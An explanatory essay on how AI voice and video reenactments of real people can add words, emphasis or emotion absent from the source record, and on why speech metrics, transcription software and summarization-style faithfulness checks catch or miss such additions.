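# Checking that AI reenactments of real people add nothing to the source record

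## What a reenactment generates and what it takes from the record

An AI reenactment is generated speech or video presented as a real person saying something. Often the person is dead or left no recording of the words. A letter writer may never have read the letter aloud, and a witness's testimony may survive only as typescript. Documentary makers, bereaved families and civic-education projects have used reenactments. Most of them use a voice clone, a speech generator set to sound like a particular person, and some add a video generator that moves the person's face in time with the speech.

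A reenactment's source record is the recordings, transcripts or writings that someone can check it against. The record nearly always contains less detail than the performance. For example, a transcript omits the person's voice, and an audio recording omits their face. The software has to supply whatever the record lacks, since nobody can speak a sentence aloud without giving it some pitch, speed and loudness. An audience may take these additions for the person's own and believe that the person said, stressed or felt something for which there is no evidence.

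### Four kinds of reenactment

How much there is to check depends mostly on how much of the performance is new, so sorting reenactments by what their makers generated is more useful for checking them than sorting them by type. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) uses nine dimensions to separate legacy avatars, private "griefbots" that imitate a dead relative, celebrity simulations and institutional avatars. That classification helps with questions of ethics and regulation, but it is less useful for comparing a reenactment with the record, because a celebrity simulation and a legacy avatar may pose exactly the same problem while two griefbots pose different ones.

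The most limited reenactments generate only the picture. On the Docket's *Experience the Supreme Court Like Never Before*, from a nonprofit project, plays unaltered recordings of US Supreme Court justices over AI-animated still images of them.

Other reenactments keep the person's real words and generate the voice, and sometimes the face. The 2021 documentary *Roadrunner*, about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, used a voice clone to speak sentences he had written.

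Sometimes a relative or a producer writes the words too. According to Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), a video at an Arizona sentencing hearing showed an avatar of Chris Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting, addressing the man who shot him. The state later described the video as clearly credited to Pelkey's sister.

Finally, some systems produce new answers on demand. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) gives the example of Project December, which people have used to converse with an AI model trained on a dead relative's texts. It also mentions HereAfter AI, which lets family members ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. A service could do that just by choosing among old recordings, so a conversational interface alone does not show whether a product generates new answers.

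A script-bound system speaks fixed text, while an open-ended one composes new sentences in the person's name. Someone can check a script-bound reenactment in full before anyone else sees it, which isn't possible with an open-ended one.

### From a script and a sample to speech

Suppose a witness in a lawsuit over a car crash says in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), "I never told him the brakes were safe. I wish I had checked them." Only the typed transcript survives. A film-maker wants an audience to hear the testimony and has an old voicemail from the witness.

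The software first rewrites the script into the words a speaker would say, a step that developers call text normalization. The brakes testimony needs none, but a deposition full of dates, sums and initials does. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, tested a Turkish speech generator on 96 sentences containing digits. When the model received the raw text, not one sentence came through with every critical part, such as an amount or a date, intact. After a set of rules had spelled the numbers out, 86 did. (A larger model they tried coped much better with raw text, so the size of the effect is probably peculiar to theirs.)

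Next the software condenses the voicemail into a numerical description of the voice, covering its timbre, accent and cadence. Ten seconds of audio is enough for the voice cloner inside *Avatar V* (2026), a talking-video system from HeyGen, and Saygili and colleagues got their best results with 20 to 30 seconds.

Then comes the speech itself. HeyGen's researchers describe one design in *HeyGen Voice* (2026). The model builds speech out of acoustic codes, which are entries in a fixed catalogue of short sound patterns, and it generates one code after another. The probability of each code depends on the script x, on a block of conditioning information P that includes the description of the voice, and on all the codes so far:

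p(a₁, …, a_T | x, P) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x, P)

The software samples from these probabilities, so two runs on the same script can give different readings. A second network converts the finished sequence of codes into a sound wave.

The formula does not include how the witness spoke at the deposition, so her delivery, meaning everything in a spoken performance apart from the words, has to come from P or from the model's general tendencies. HeyGen's system offers two settings. In one, a language model writes a short description from a picture of the scene and a requested style, and the delivery follows both the picture and the description. A sample description in the paper calls the speaker's tone "upbeat, encouraging and authoritative". In the other, the speech continues in the manner of the sample recording. The film-maker can therefore have the witness testify in a way that suits a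 pictured courtroom, or as she sounded on the phone. A recording of the deposition would be a better sample, but a film-maker who had one would have little reason to clone the voice.

In HeyGen's listening tests, 72% of the listeners who expressed a preference judged the setting that continues the sample closer to the real voice. But when asked which voice they would pick to narrate a whole lesson, 74% chose the other setting.

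Listeners also tend to prefer expressive speech. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), they preferred clones made from highly expressive samples 75.7% of the time. HeyGen trained an optional final stage of its model on pairs of readings from which people had picked the more expressive and natural one. But an expressive reading can easily convey the wrong emotion. Of the generators that *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) compares, the most expressive also had the lowest score for emotional similarity, probably because it had to infer the emotion from the text alone.

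### From speech to a talking face

Methods for animating a face differ in how much real footage they keep. Among the systems that *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) surveys, Wav2Lip changes only the mouth region. SadTalker predicts expression and head position for a 3D face model. EMO and Hallo generate the whole moving portrait from the audio. VLOGGER starts from a single photograph and also generates the upper body and hand gestures.

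*Avatar V* describes a commercial product that takes a short video of the person, an audio track (real or cloned) and a text description of the scene. The system makes a still image of the person in that scene, then generates video in stretches of about 6.4 seconds, each beginning from the last frames of the one before. One part of the network matches the mouth shapes to the sounds. Another reproduces the person's habitual expressions and talking rhythm from the reference video, so here too the manner comes from a different occasion than the one being reenacted. A last pass sharpens the picture, especially around the mouth.

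In *OmniHuman-1.5* (Jiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one language model infers the speaker's persona, emotion and intent from the picture and the audio. A second turns this description into a shot-by-shot plan of expressions and actions, which the video generator follows. The resulting face acts out a guess about what the speaker felt, so a reenactment can add emotion even when the audio is authentic and only the picture is generated.

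### Claims, emphasis and affect

The film-maker with the brakes testimony could add to it in three ways, on purpose or by accident.

The script reads a little abruptly, so the film-maker changes the second sentence to "I wish I had checked them when he asked me to." The five new words add the claim that the driver asked for a check. A claim is a single statement that someone can compare with the record on its own. The transcript contains no such request, and whether he made one could matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

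A voice clone can add emphasis without changing the words, by making one word stand out through pitch, length or loudness. If the clone says "I never told *him* the brakes were safe", many listeners will suppose that the witness told somebody else. If it stresses *told* instead, they may suspect that she let him believe it without saying so.

Affect is the feeling that a voice or face conveys. Suppose the reenactment's voice cracks on "I wish I had checked them" and the eyes fill with tears. The words express regret, but the transcript does not show whether it was mild hindsight or crushing guilt. A flat reading is not a safe default either, because it may make the witness sound as if she did not care.

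### What developers measure

Developers of speech generators routinely report word error rate, similarity to the speaker's voice, and listeners' ratings of naturalness. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the weaknesses of each measure, and the brakes testimony shows what those weaknesses mean for a reenactment.

To measure word error rate, speech-recognition software transcribes the generated speech, and a program compares the transcript with the script word by word. The rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the script. Good systems now make almost no errors by this measure. HeyGen's system made errors in 0.015% of characters over 1,000 test utterances in ten languages, counting only errors on which two automatic checks agreed, and its researchers concluded that the test no longer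 distinguishes between systems. But Saygili and colleagues found that their model skipped 21.9% of words when it continued directly from the sample recording, compared with 1.7% when it used the sample only as a guide to the voice.

The rate also weights all words equally, as Yang and colleagues point out. In the 14-word brakes testimony, dropping "never" reverses the meaning but counts as one error in 14, about 7%, the same as dropping "the".

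The check would give all three of the film-maker's additions an error score of zero. It compares the speech with the script, and the script already contains "when he asked me to". Comparing the speech with the deposition transcript would count those five words as insertions against the transcript's 14, an error rate of 36%, but it would still miss the stress on *him* and the cracking voice.

A neural network trained to recognize speakers measures how similar the generated voice is to the speaker's. It converts the sample and the generated speech into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Yang and colleagues warn that background noise and word choice can shift the score. According to *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), recent clones match or exceed real recordings on this measure, yet people can tell their own clone from their own recording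 with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech). In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, training for expressiveness lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.59 in English. Listeners also found the voice less like the original, so a low score may mean a changed manner of speaking, a worse copy of the voice, or both.

Naturalness ratings usually come from listeners who score each clip from one to five, and a convincing sob would score well. In *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026) had 150 people rate five speech generators on how human they sounded and how well they suited five roles. The two ratings were positively correlated for an actor (rank correlation 0.47) and negatively correlated for an AI assistant (−0.44). Listeners agreed little with one another, which suggests that even asking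 them directly whether a delivery fits will produce noisy answers.

The measures for video have the same gap. Developers score how well the lips match the sound and how closely the face resembles the person. *Avatar V* scored 8.97 on a standard lip-sync measure and the real footage scored 7.93, so the measure cannot be a test of faithfulness to what happened. *Avatar V*'s human raters judged identity, lip sync, motion, visual flaws and picture quality, but were not asked whether the person had actually made the expression shown.

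None of the routine measures tests whether a reenactment has added emphasis or feeling. HeyGen's researchers write that their training signals for intelligibility and voice similarity "do not directly evaluate" emphasis or emotional delivery. Besides reporting word error rate and voice similarity, *EmphTTS* (2026) uses a separate detector to find which words the generated voice stresses, and scores the results on 903 sentences whose intended stresses were known in advance. A typed deposition does not mark which words the witness stressed, so it lacks the information this test needs. Yang and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a list of emotions or on a scale for their strength. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) instructs an automatic evaluator to judge whether the type of emotion suits the text, so a tearful "I wish I had checked them" would pass regardless of how the witness sounded.

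## What the record fixes and what it leaves open

How much a reenactment adds depends on the record its makers start from. The film-maker in the brakes case would have nothing to invent if he or she had a video of the deposition, but would have to guess even the wording if only a lawyer's notes were available.

A record fixes a detail of an event if accepting the record means accepting one particular answer about that detail. An audio recording of a witness fixes which word she stressed, but a typed transcript usually does not, because a reader can accept every line and still believe that she stressed *him*, *told*, or no word in particular.

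| Record | Words | Emphasis | Affect | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Yes, where audible | Yes | What the voice and face showed | Yes, within the frame |
| Audio | Yes, where audible | Yes | What the voice showed | No |
| Verbatim transcript | Yes, including false starts | Only if the transcriber marked it | Only noted events, such as crying | Only noted gestures |
| Tidied transcript | Mostly | No | Rarely | Only noted gestures |
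| Letter | Yes, as writing | Underlining at most | Only what the words express | No |
| Notes | The gist, in the note-taker's words | No | The note-taker's impression, if any | The note-taker's description, if any |
| A relative's memory | The gist and perhaps a few phrases | Rarely | The relative's impression | The relative's description |

Even a video establishes only what the person's voice and face did, so two viewers can watch the same tears and disagree about whether the person was sorry.

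A letter is better evidence of exact wording than a transcript, because the writer chose the words, the commas and the underlining. But it does not show that the writer ever spoke those words. When the voice clone in *Roadrunner* read out sentences Anthony Bourdain had written, it added the act of speaking them.

### What transcribers leave out

Court transcripts are closer to verbatim than most, but they leave out many details that matter for recreating a voice. The Judicial Conference's *Transcript Format*, which sets the rules for US federal courts, requires reporters to keep grammatical errors, changes of thought and misstatements as spoken. Reporters normally drop false starts, stutters and "uhms and ahs", unless dropping them could change a statement's meaning. Gestures and long pauses appear only if a lawyer or the judge mentions them aloud. If a witness sat silent for ten seconds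 before saying "I never told him the brakes were safe" and nobody remarked on it, the transcript would run straight from the question to the answer. The reporter also adds the commas and other punctuation, which must follow standard usage.

Private firms have their own conventions. Under Parrot's *Clean Verbatim* rules, transcribers keep a witness's speech in full but tidy everyone else's. In the firm's example, a lawyer begins "You said you were driving", breaks off, and asks whether the witness was driving with the sunroof open. The cleaned transcript leaves out the first attempt. If the witness hesitates in her reply, the transcript shows her hesitating after a smoother question than the one she heard.

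A reader cannot always tell how much a transcript has been edited. *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings, 2001) concerns a court reporter who prepared a verbatim deposition transcript, including "huh-uhs" and a note that the witness nodded. The firm that had hired the reporter edited the text and sent it out under the reporter's signature.

### What transcribers and software get wrong

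Transcribers also mishear. Certifying bodies require court reporters to reach 95% or 98% accuracy, but Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, found that reporters in Philadelphia consistently missed that standard with African American English. According to Jones and Kalbfeld's own summary, the test used 83 sentences taken from real speech and recorded by native speakers of the dialect. They played each sentence twice to 27 working court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, who said the audio was better than they were used to in court.

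The transcribers got 82.9% of the words right but only 59.5% of the sentences, and 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions changed who did something, or what, when or where. "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and loses the negative. The researchers chose sentences with particular dialect features, so these rates do not apply to testimony in general, but they do show that a certified record can be badly wrong for some speakers.

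One of the errors came from emphasis. In the same dialect, a stressed *been* places an event well in the past (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). A reporter heard "That cop partner been got transferred" and wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." A reenactment based on that transcript would introduce a man called Ben, and comparing it word by word with the transcript would not reveal the error.

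Transcription software can also write fluent sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, in spring 2023. The clips came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a comparison group. Whisper invented text in 187 clips (1.4%), and 38% of the transcriptions with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship. When one speaker told a story about a father who meant to climb a tree with a ladder, Whisper added "That's my daughter" at the end.

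The count is probably too low, because the researchers looked for text that changed between two runs and so missed any invented text that was the same both times. OpenAI's later updates had reduced the failures to 12 of the 187 clips by December 2023.

Clips with more silence were more likely to fail. That is worrying for reenactments, since people often pause when they talk about something painful. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), Whisper invented text in four of 16 whole conversations. In one, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper inserted a sentence that ended "My wife, whom I loved so much." If her family had made a voice clone read that transcript, it would have spoken the invented sentence in her voice.

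Koenecke and colleagues found no such inventions when they ran the same 187 clips through recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so this was not a fair test of the other recognizers. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognizers that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in June 2025, three of them from Nvidia. All seven invented text, on 21% to 44% of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls.

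The researchers deliberately chose hard clips, the ones on which the recognizers disagreed most, so these rates are far above what a typical user would see. A language model graded the inventions and judged at least a quarter of each recognizer's to be severe distortions of meaning. Some inventions appeared in transcripts with a word error rate of only about 6%. The best automatic detector caught 58.5% of the inventions in one Whisper model's output, and nearly half of its alarms were false. The people who checked the clips by ear also found frequent mistakes in the reference transcripts supplied with the recordings.

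The best speech recognition systems of 2026 almost never invent anything on clean speech. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports a rate of 0.002% on its Mandarin benchmarks, or about one sample in 50,000. Noise makes a large difference. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two language models that take speech as input had consistently low rates on one collection of recordings but rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls. Whisper still writes sentences for audio that contains no speech, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that it did so in 40.3% of about 300,000 runs.

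A family's old cassettes probably resemble the telephone calls more than the benchmarks, so if a recording exists, someone should listen to it and check the transcript before anyone voices the transcript. Running the transcription software twice and comparing the results, as Koenecke and colleagues did, is an easy way to find some of the passages that need checking.

### Does every voicing add something?

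Even if the transcript of the brakes testimony is accurate to the last word, arguably nobody can voice it without adding to it. Speech must have some pitch and timing, which the text doesn't specify, and listeners draw conclusions from both.

The first premise holds, since even a whisper has timing, but the claim that text fixes neither is a little too strong. If the lawyer's question was "You told the driver the brakes were safe, didn't you?", the natural answer stresses *never*, and a reading that stressed *him* would sound strange. Context rules out some deliveries in this way but leaves many others open, because it does not show how long the witness waited, how fast she spoke or whether her voice shook.

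A more detailed transcript could record some of this, but readers may not interpret the marks the way listeners interpret the sounds. In *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts*, Tompkinson and Haworth (2024) gave people a mock police interview as audio, as a plain transcript or as a transcript that marked features such as pauses and emphasis. The extra detail did not reliably bring readers' impressions of the interviewee closer to listeners' impressions.

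There is fairly good evidence that listeners draw conclusions from delivery. In *For the Record*, Deamer, Richardson and colleagues (2022) used three minutes of a real interview with a suspect in a British murder inquiry. Thirty people heard the recording and thirty read a transcript that marked pauses, stress and sniffing. The readers were more likely to find the suspect anxious, agitated and defensive, and to judge her account untrue. The two groups did not differ significantly on her credibility, the plausibility of her story or whether a court should find her guilty. The study made more than 20 comparisons on 60 people, so any single difference could be due to chance, but nine were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

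The participants' comments are more useful here than the ratings. One listener thought the suspect's short, sharp "no"s sounded insincere. Another took her lack of hesitation as a sign that her story was true. Both had heard the same recording and treated the timing of her answers as evidence, but they disagreed about what it showed.

Listeners draw conclusions from a flat voice too, so even a careful film-maker who keeps the voice level can still add something to the testimony. Another of Deamer and colleagues' listeners thought that the suspect sounded "rehearsed and unnatural" partly because she did not stutter much. A voice clone reading a transcript from which the hesitations have been removed will not stutter at all, which makes the witness sound more fluent than they were.

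A better reply is that ordinary defaults carry no message. Most people let their pitch fall at the end of a statement and speak at a moderate pace, so a listener who hears a clone do the same learns nothing from it. A little probability shows when this is right. Suppose a listener is wondering whether the witness felt crushing guilt or only mild regret. After hearing an even delivery of "I wish I had checked them", the odds of guilt should be:

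odds after = odds before × P(even voice | guilt) / P(even voice | mild regret)

If both kinds of witness would be equally likely to speak evenly, the fraction is 1 and the delivery carries no information. That is roughly true of a sentence such as "The garage is on Mill Road," but much less likely to be true of "I wish I had checked them." Suppose, for illustration, that a guilt-stricken witness would speak the second line evenly one time in five and a mildly regretful one three times in five. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the witness is guilt-stricken at one in four. So the reply holds for much of any transcript but fails for the lines where the speaker's feelings matter, which are often the lines a film-maker wants to use.

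But the calculation assumes that the witness chose the even voice. If the software chose it, and would have read the line evenly whatever she felt, the fraction is 1 again and a well-informed listener should learn nothing from the delivery. This leads to the last reply, that listeners discount a reader's manner. People routinely do this. When a friend with a cold reads out an aunt's letter, nobody concludes that the aunt has a cold.

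In "Quotations as Demonstrations" (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argue that a person who quotes someone is giving a demonstration, and depicts only some aspects of the original. Shan (2012), in *Metadiscourse as Unquotation*, quotes one of their examples, in which Alice tells Ben what George said and chooses to depict only the question he asked and the timidity with which he asked it. These aspects are *depictive* and make up the quotation proper. George spoke French, but Alice speaks English, and in her own pitch. Her language and pitch are *supportive*, since she needs some language and some pitch to give the demonstration at all. If she titters and smirks, those aspects are *annotative*, her own comment on George. Anything left over is *incidental*. Alice intends Ben to see this division, and to take only the question and the timidity as George's.

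Ben can do so partly because Alice's pitch is obviously her own. He therefore doesn't wonder whether George spoke that way. A voice clone removes that cue. The software has to choose some pitch and timing to produce the sentence, so these are supportive in Clark and Gerrig's sense, but they sound depictive because the listener hears them in the witness's voice. A sob that the film-maker chose as a comment on the testimony also sounds depictive.

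In Deamer and colleagues' experiment, listeners' comments described the suspect's emotion as genuine 22 times, against twice among readers of the transcript. Listeners judged the emotion for themselves, whereas readers knew they were relying on a transcriber, and one wrote of being "told" that she was emotional. A voice clone puts its audience in the listeners' position, even though only a transcript supports what they hear. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment heard a clone. Listeners who know that a voice is synthetic may well be more guarded, and I expect them to discount what they hear somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

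How much of the argument holds depends on what "adds" means. Reading a text aloud always adds sounds that the text does not specify, and none of the replies changes that. Whether the reading also adds a conclusion depends on the line, the delivery and the audience.

### Three standards for adding nothing

Under the strict standard, a reenactment may contain nothing that the record leaves undetermined. No voicing of a letter or a transcript can meet this standard. On the Docket's videos of the US Supreme Court also fall short, even with a sound recording, because the recording does not show how the justices' faces moved. Applying the standard to a whole performance amounts to a ban, but applying it only to the words is practical, because a script either matches the transcript or does not.

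Another standard rules out added inferences, which are conclusions that people draw more often from the reenactment than from the record itself. Checking for them requires comparing people who see the reenactment with people who see the record. Under this standard, a voice clone can have a pitch and a pace as long as they don't lead to added inferences.

In Deamer and colleagues' experiment, people who heard the real recording were more likely than those who read the transcript to find the suspect calm, cooperative and truthful. The real recording would therefore fail the effect standard if it were judged against its own transcript. The standard protects whatever impression the record gives of a person, even a misleading one.

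Under the attribution standard, which follows from Clark and Gerrig's account, a reenactment may not present anything as the person's own that is not. An actor can read the testimony in the actor's own voice, as Alice does for George, if the audience understands whose voice it is. The standard's weakness is that people may be swayed by a manner they know belongs to someone else. Barristers in England and Wales read transcripts of police interviews aloud in court, and jurors know that the barrister is not the suspect. Haworth nevertheless wants courts to abandon the practice, as Tompkinson and Haworth report, and counts it as part of a "routine contamination" of evidence.

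The brakes testimony comes out differently under each standard, depending on who reads it and how:

| Version of the testimony | Strict | By effect | By attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled clone adds "when he asked me to" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unlabelled clone stresses *him* | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Unlabelled clone's voice cracks on "I wish I had checked them" | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
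| Unlabelled clone reads evenly | Fails | Uncertain | Fails |
| Credited actor reads evenly | Fails | Uncertain | Passes |
| Credited actor weeps | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |

The clone's even reading is the hardest case. It fails when judged by attribution, because the film presents the pace and pitch as the witness's when they came from a voicemail and the model's tendencies. Judged by effect, "I never told him the brakes were safe" might well pass, particularly if the film includes the lawyer's question. "I wish I had checked them" is more doubtful, because viewers who want to know how sorry she was will listen to the voice for an answer.

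The film-maker could reasonably hold the script and the delivery to different standards. Only the script can fully meet the strict one, so the film-maker should test what audiences conclude from the delivery and tell them plainly that it did not come from the witness.

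## Added claims and the tests borrowed from summarization

A film-maker who wants a reenactment to add nothing must compare the script with the record to catch invented lines, and the generated speech with the script. The latter is a re-transcription check, the test behind word error rate. With script-bound speech, software can make both comparisons in seconds, but it usually reports each result as a word error rate, which is a poor guide to whether the reenactment has added anything.

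### Why word error rate misleads

The program that calculates the rate lines up the two texts with the fewest possible changes and counts each change equally, so dropping "never" from the 14-word brakes testimony gives a rate of only 7%.

Suppose the clone instead says "I never told him that those brakes were safe. I do wish I'd checked them." The program counts "that" and "do" as insertions, "those" as a substitution, and "I'd" as a substitution plus a deletion, because one word has replaced two. Five errors against the original 14 words give an error rate of 36%, though the meaning is unchanged. Some programs expand contractions first, which would lower the rate to 21%. Adding "when he asked me to" also counts as five errors, so the harmless rewording and the invented claim get the same score.

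Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, note that "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each differ from "I was at home" by one word, so all three have a word error rate of 25%. The researchers ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of the Whisper speech recognizer, on about five minutes of clear speech from each of 13 young British men with regional accents, then sorted the errors by hand. Errors made up around 10% of the transcripts. Of the substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning, some only slightly, as when "didn't know" became "don't know", and 26.5% lost the meaning but still made sense and sounded like what the man had said. In one error that read perfectly well, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

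A re-transcription check depends on a recognizer of this kind, so the recognizer's errors can distort the result. They may raise a false alarm, as when CrisperWhisper transcribed "brakes" as "breaks", or hide a real slip. Harrington and colleagues found that the recognizer tended to produce a grammatical sentence rather than an exact one, writing "for a long time" where the speaker had said "for long time". It also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. If a clone dropped a word of the testimony, the recognizer might well put it back, and the check would report no error.

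Listening to the clone with the script in hand is not much safer, because people tend to hear what they have just read. Harrington and colleagues have extensive training in phonetics and still missed several errors on their first passes through the transcripts. In a pilot study they mention, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. The film-maker would do better to ask someone who has never seen the script to transcribe the voice.

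Several groups have proposed measures that give more weight to meaning. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests software that writes up medical consultations, adds a negation error rate, the share of conversations in which the transcript turns something like "no fever" into "fever" or the reverse. *SMART* (2026) counts the errors that change what a listener would understand. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) has a judge decide, by repeated votes, whether each transcribed utterance means the same as the original, and reports the share that differ in meaning. All three would treat the loss of "never" as serious. But the judge in the last one ignores filler words and disfluencies, so it would miss an "um" inserted before "I never told him", which could make a witness sound evasive.

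The film-maker doesn't need a rate for a reenactment presented as word for word, because the program that computes the rate already lists every difference, and a person can read that list in a few minutes.

A list of lines that differ from the record is useless when the makers have deliberately reworded the source, for example by cutting a four-hour deposition to five minutes, modernizing an eighteenth-century letter or rewriting a lawyer's notes in the first person. Almost every line will then differ, so the checker has to judge whether the meaning has changed. Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries have worked on the same problem for years.

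### Contradicting the record and going beyond it

Much of that work uses a distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic error misuses material in the source, often contradicting it, while an extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. The paper's example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and expected to face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic error. Another changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, an extrinsic error. In the brakes testimony, "I told him the brakes were safe" would be an intrinsic error and "when he asked me to" an extrinsic one.

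Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark the errors in five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by different systems and one by a journalist. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one error that all three annotators marked. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, mostly because these were the articles' opening sentences, which include true background that the rest of the article leaves out. The systems are long obsolete, but the journalists' result still matters here because it led Maynez and colleagues to argue that additions are acceptable if they are true and make the summary better. A case below shows why a reenactment can't follow that rule.

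Maynez and colleagues also looked for an automatic test that agreed with the annotators. Measures based on shared words agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.20. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43. They point out that this test can be gamed by copying the first sentence of an article, which always follows from the article. A reenactment made of a few carefully chosen quotations would also pass.

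*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets a more explicit standard, called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence s meets it if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source. Raters first read the sentence without the source and decide whether they understand it, using the preceding conversation to work out what words like "he" refer to. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the sentence. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail all count as failures, and one bad phrase fails the whole text.

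Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is right, which suits reenactments well. If the witness gave the wrong date for the crash, a faithful reenactment has to keep her mistake. A scriptwriter or language model that corrects it without saying so has attributed to her a statement she didn't make.

But the "according to" test needs a small change for reenactments. In one of their own examples, an encyclopedia entry gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. A reader can work out that he was 25 when it came out, so "According to the entry, Harrison was 25" is fine. If the two dates came from an interview with Harrison instead, a generated Harrison might say "I was 25 when it came out." That follows from what he told the interviewer, but he never said it. A claim in a reenactment is supported only if someone who accepts the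 record must also accept that the person said it, so the test should read "According to the record, the person said that s."

### Splitting a script into claims

Rashkin and colleagues' raters judged whole outputs, while many later checkers first break a text into separate claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) does this by instructing a language model to find the simplest units of information in a sentence and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone. For example, "I wish I had checked them" becomes something like "The witness wished that she had checked the brakes."

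A second model then judges each claim. An entailment model takes the source as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis, and returns a probability that the claim follows. Such models are cheap to run, but *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) warns that inventions which stay on the source's topic can mislead them. An invented line in a reenactment will nearly always stay on topic. The alternative is to show a general-purpose language model the source and the claim and ask whether one supports the other, which costs more but comes closer to human judgements. Either way, the usual summary of the results is a faithfulness score:

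score = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the film-maker thinks the witness comes across as careless and has her say, "I never told him the brakes were safe. I wish I had checked them, but the garage had just signed them off."

| Claim | In the transcript? |
|---|---|
| The witness said she never told the driver the brakes were safe | Yes |
| The witness said she wished she had checked the brakes | Yes |
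| The witness said the garage had just signed the brakes off | No |

Two of the three claims are supported, so the score is 0.67. The score depends heavily on how the software splits the text. If it splits the last claim into three, covering the garage's inspection, its approval and the timing, the score falls to two in five, or 0.40. The score also depends on the length of the script. If the film-maker puts the same invention into a script with 99 supported claims, the score is 0.99, although the invention does just as much harm.

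Splitting a sentence into separate claims also removes the word "but". In the transcript the witness only regrets what she failed to do, while in the reenactment she also gives an excuse. The software still passes "I wish I had checked them" because that sentence, on its own, matches the record.

People make a similar mistake when they judge a text as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) give the example of a three-sentence summary with one error, which scores 0.67 when its sentence scores are averaged but fails under the strict rule that every sentence must have support. Benchmarks rely on human annotators applying the strict rule. To test whether they do, Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In two collections, the human labels matched the average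 more closely than the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in the four collections. An annotator reviewed up to 25 from each collection and confirmed between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences as real errors. The samples are small (one had only 10 flagged sentences), but the results suggest that a producer who reads a script once and finds it broadly true to the transcript could still miss errors.

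The film-maker should therefore ignore the average and check whether any claim lacks support. This strict rule can also raise false alarms, because automatic judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one supported claim in 20, and its mistakes were independent, a script with 60 claims, all supported, would be flagged at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A person should check each flagged claim against the transcript, and only that person should decide whether to change the script.

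### How often the detectors are wrong

Researchers test these judges, usually called hallucination detectors, on texts that people have labelled, and the results vary greatly with the choice of texts. To find hard cases, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 660 summaries by ten language models for *FaithBench*, favouring source passages where popular detectors had disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators marked the errors. The best detector scored 58% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad texts that a detector catches and the share of good texts that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

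That result soon became outdated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.0% on FaithBench as a judge prompted with a method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o scored 79.5% with the same method, compared with 56% when Bao and colleagues simply asked it for a verdict, so at least part of the improvement seems to have come from the prompt.

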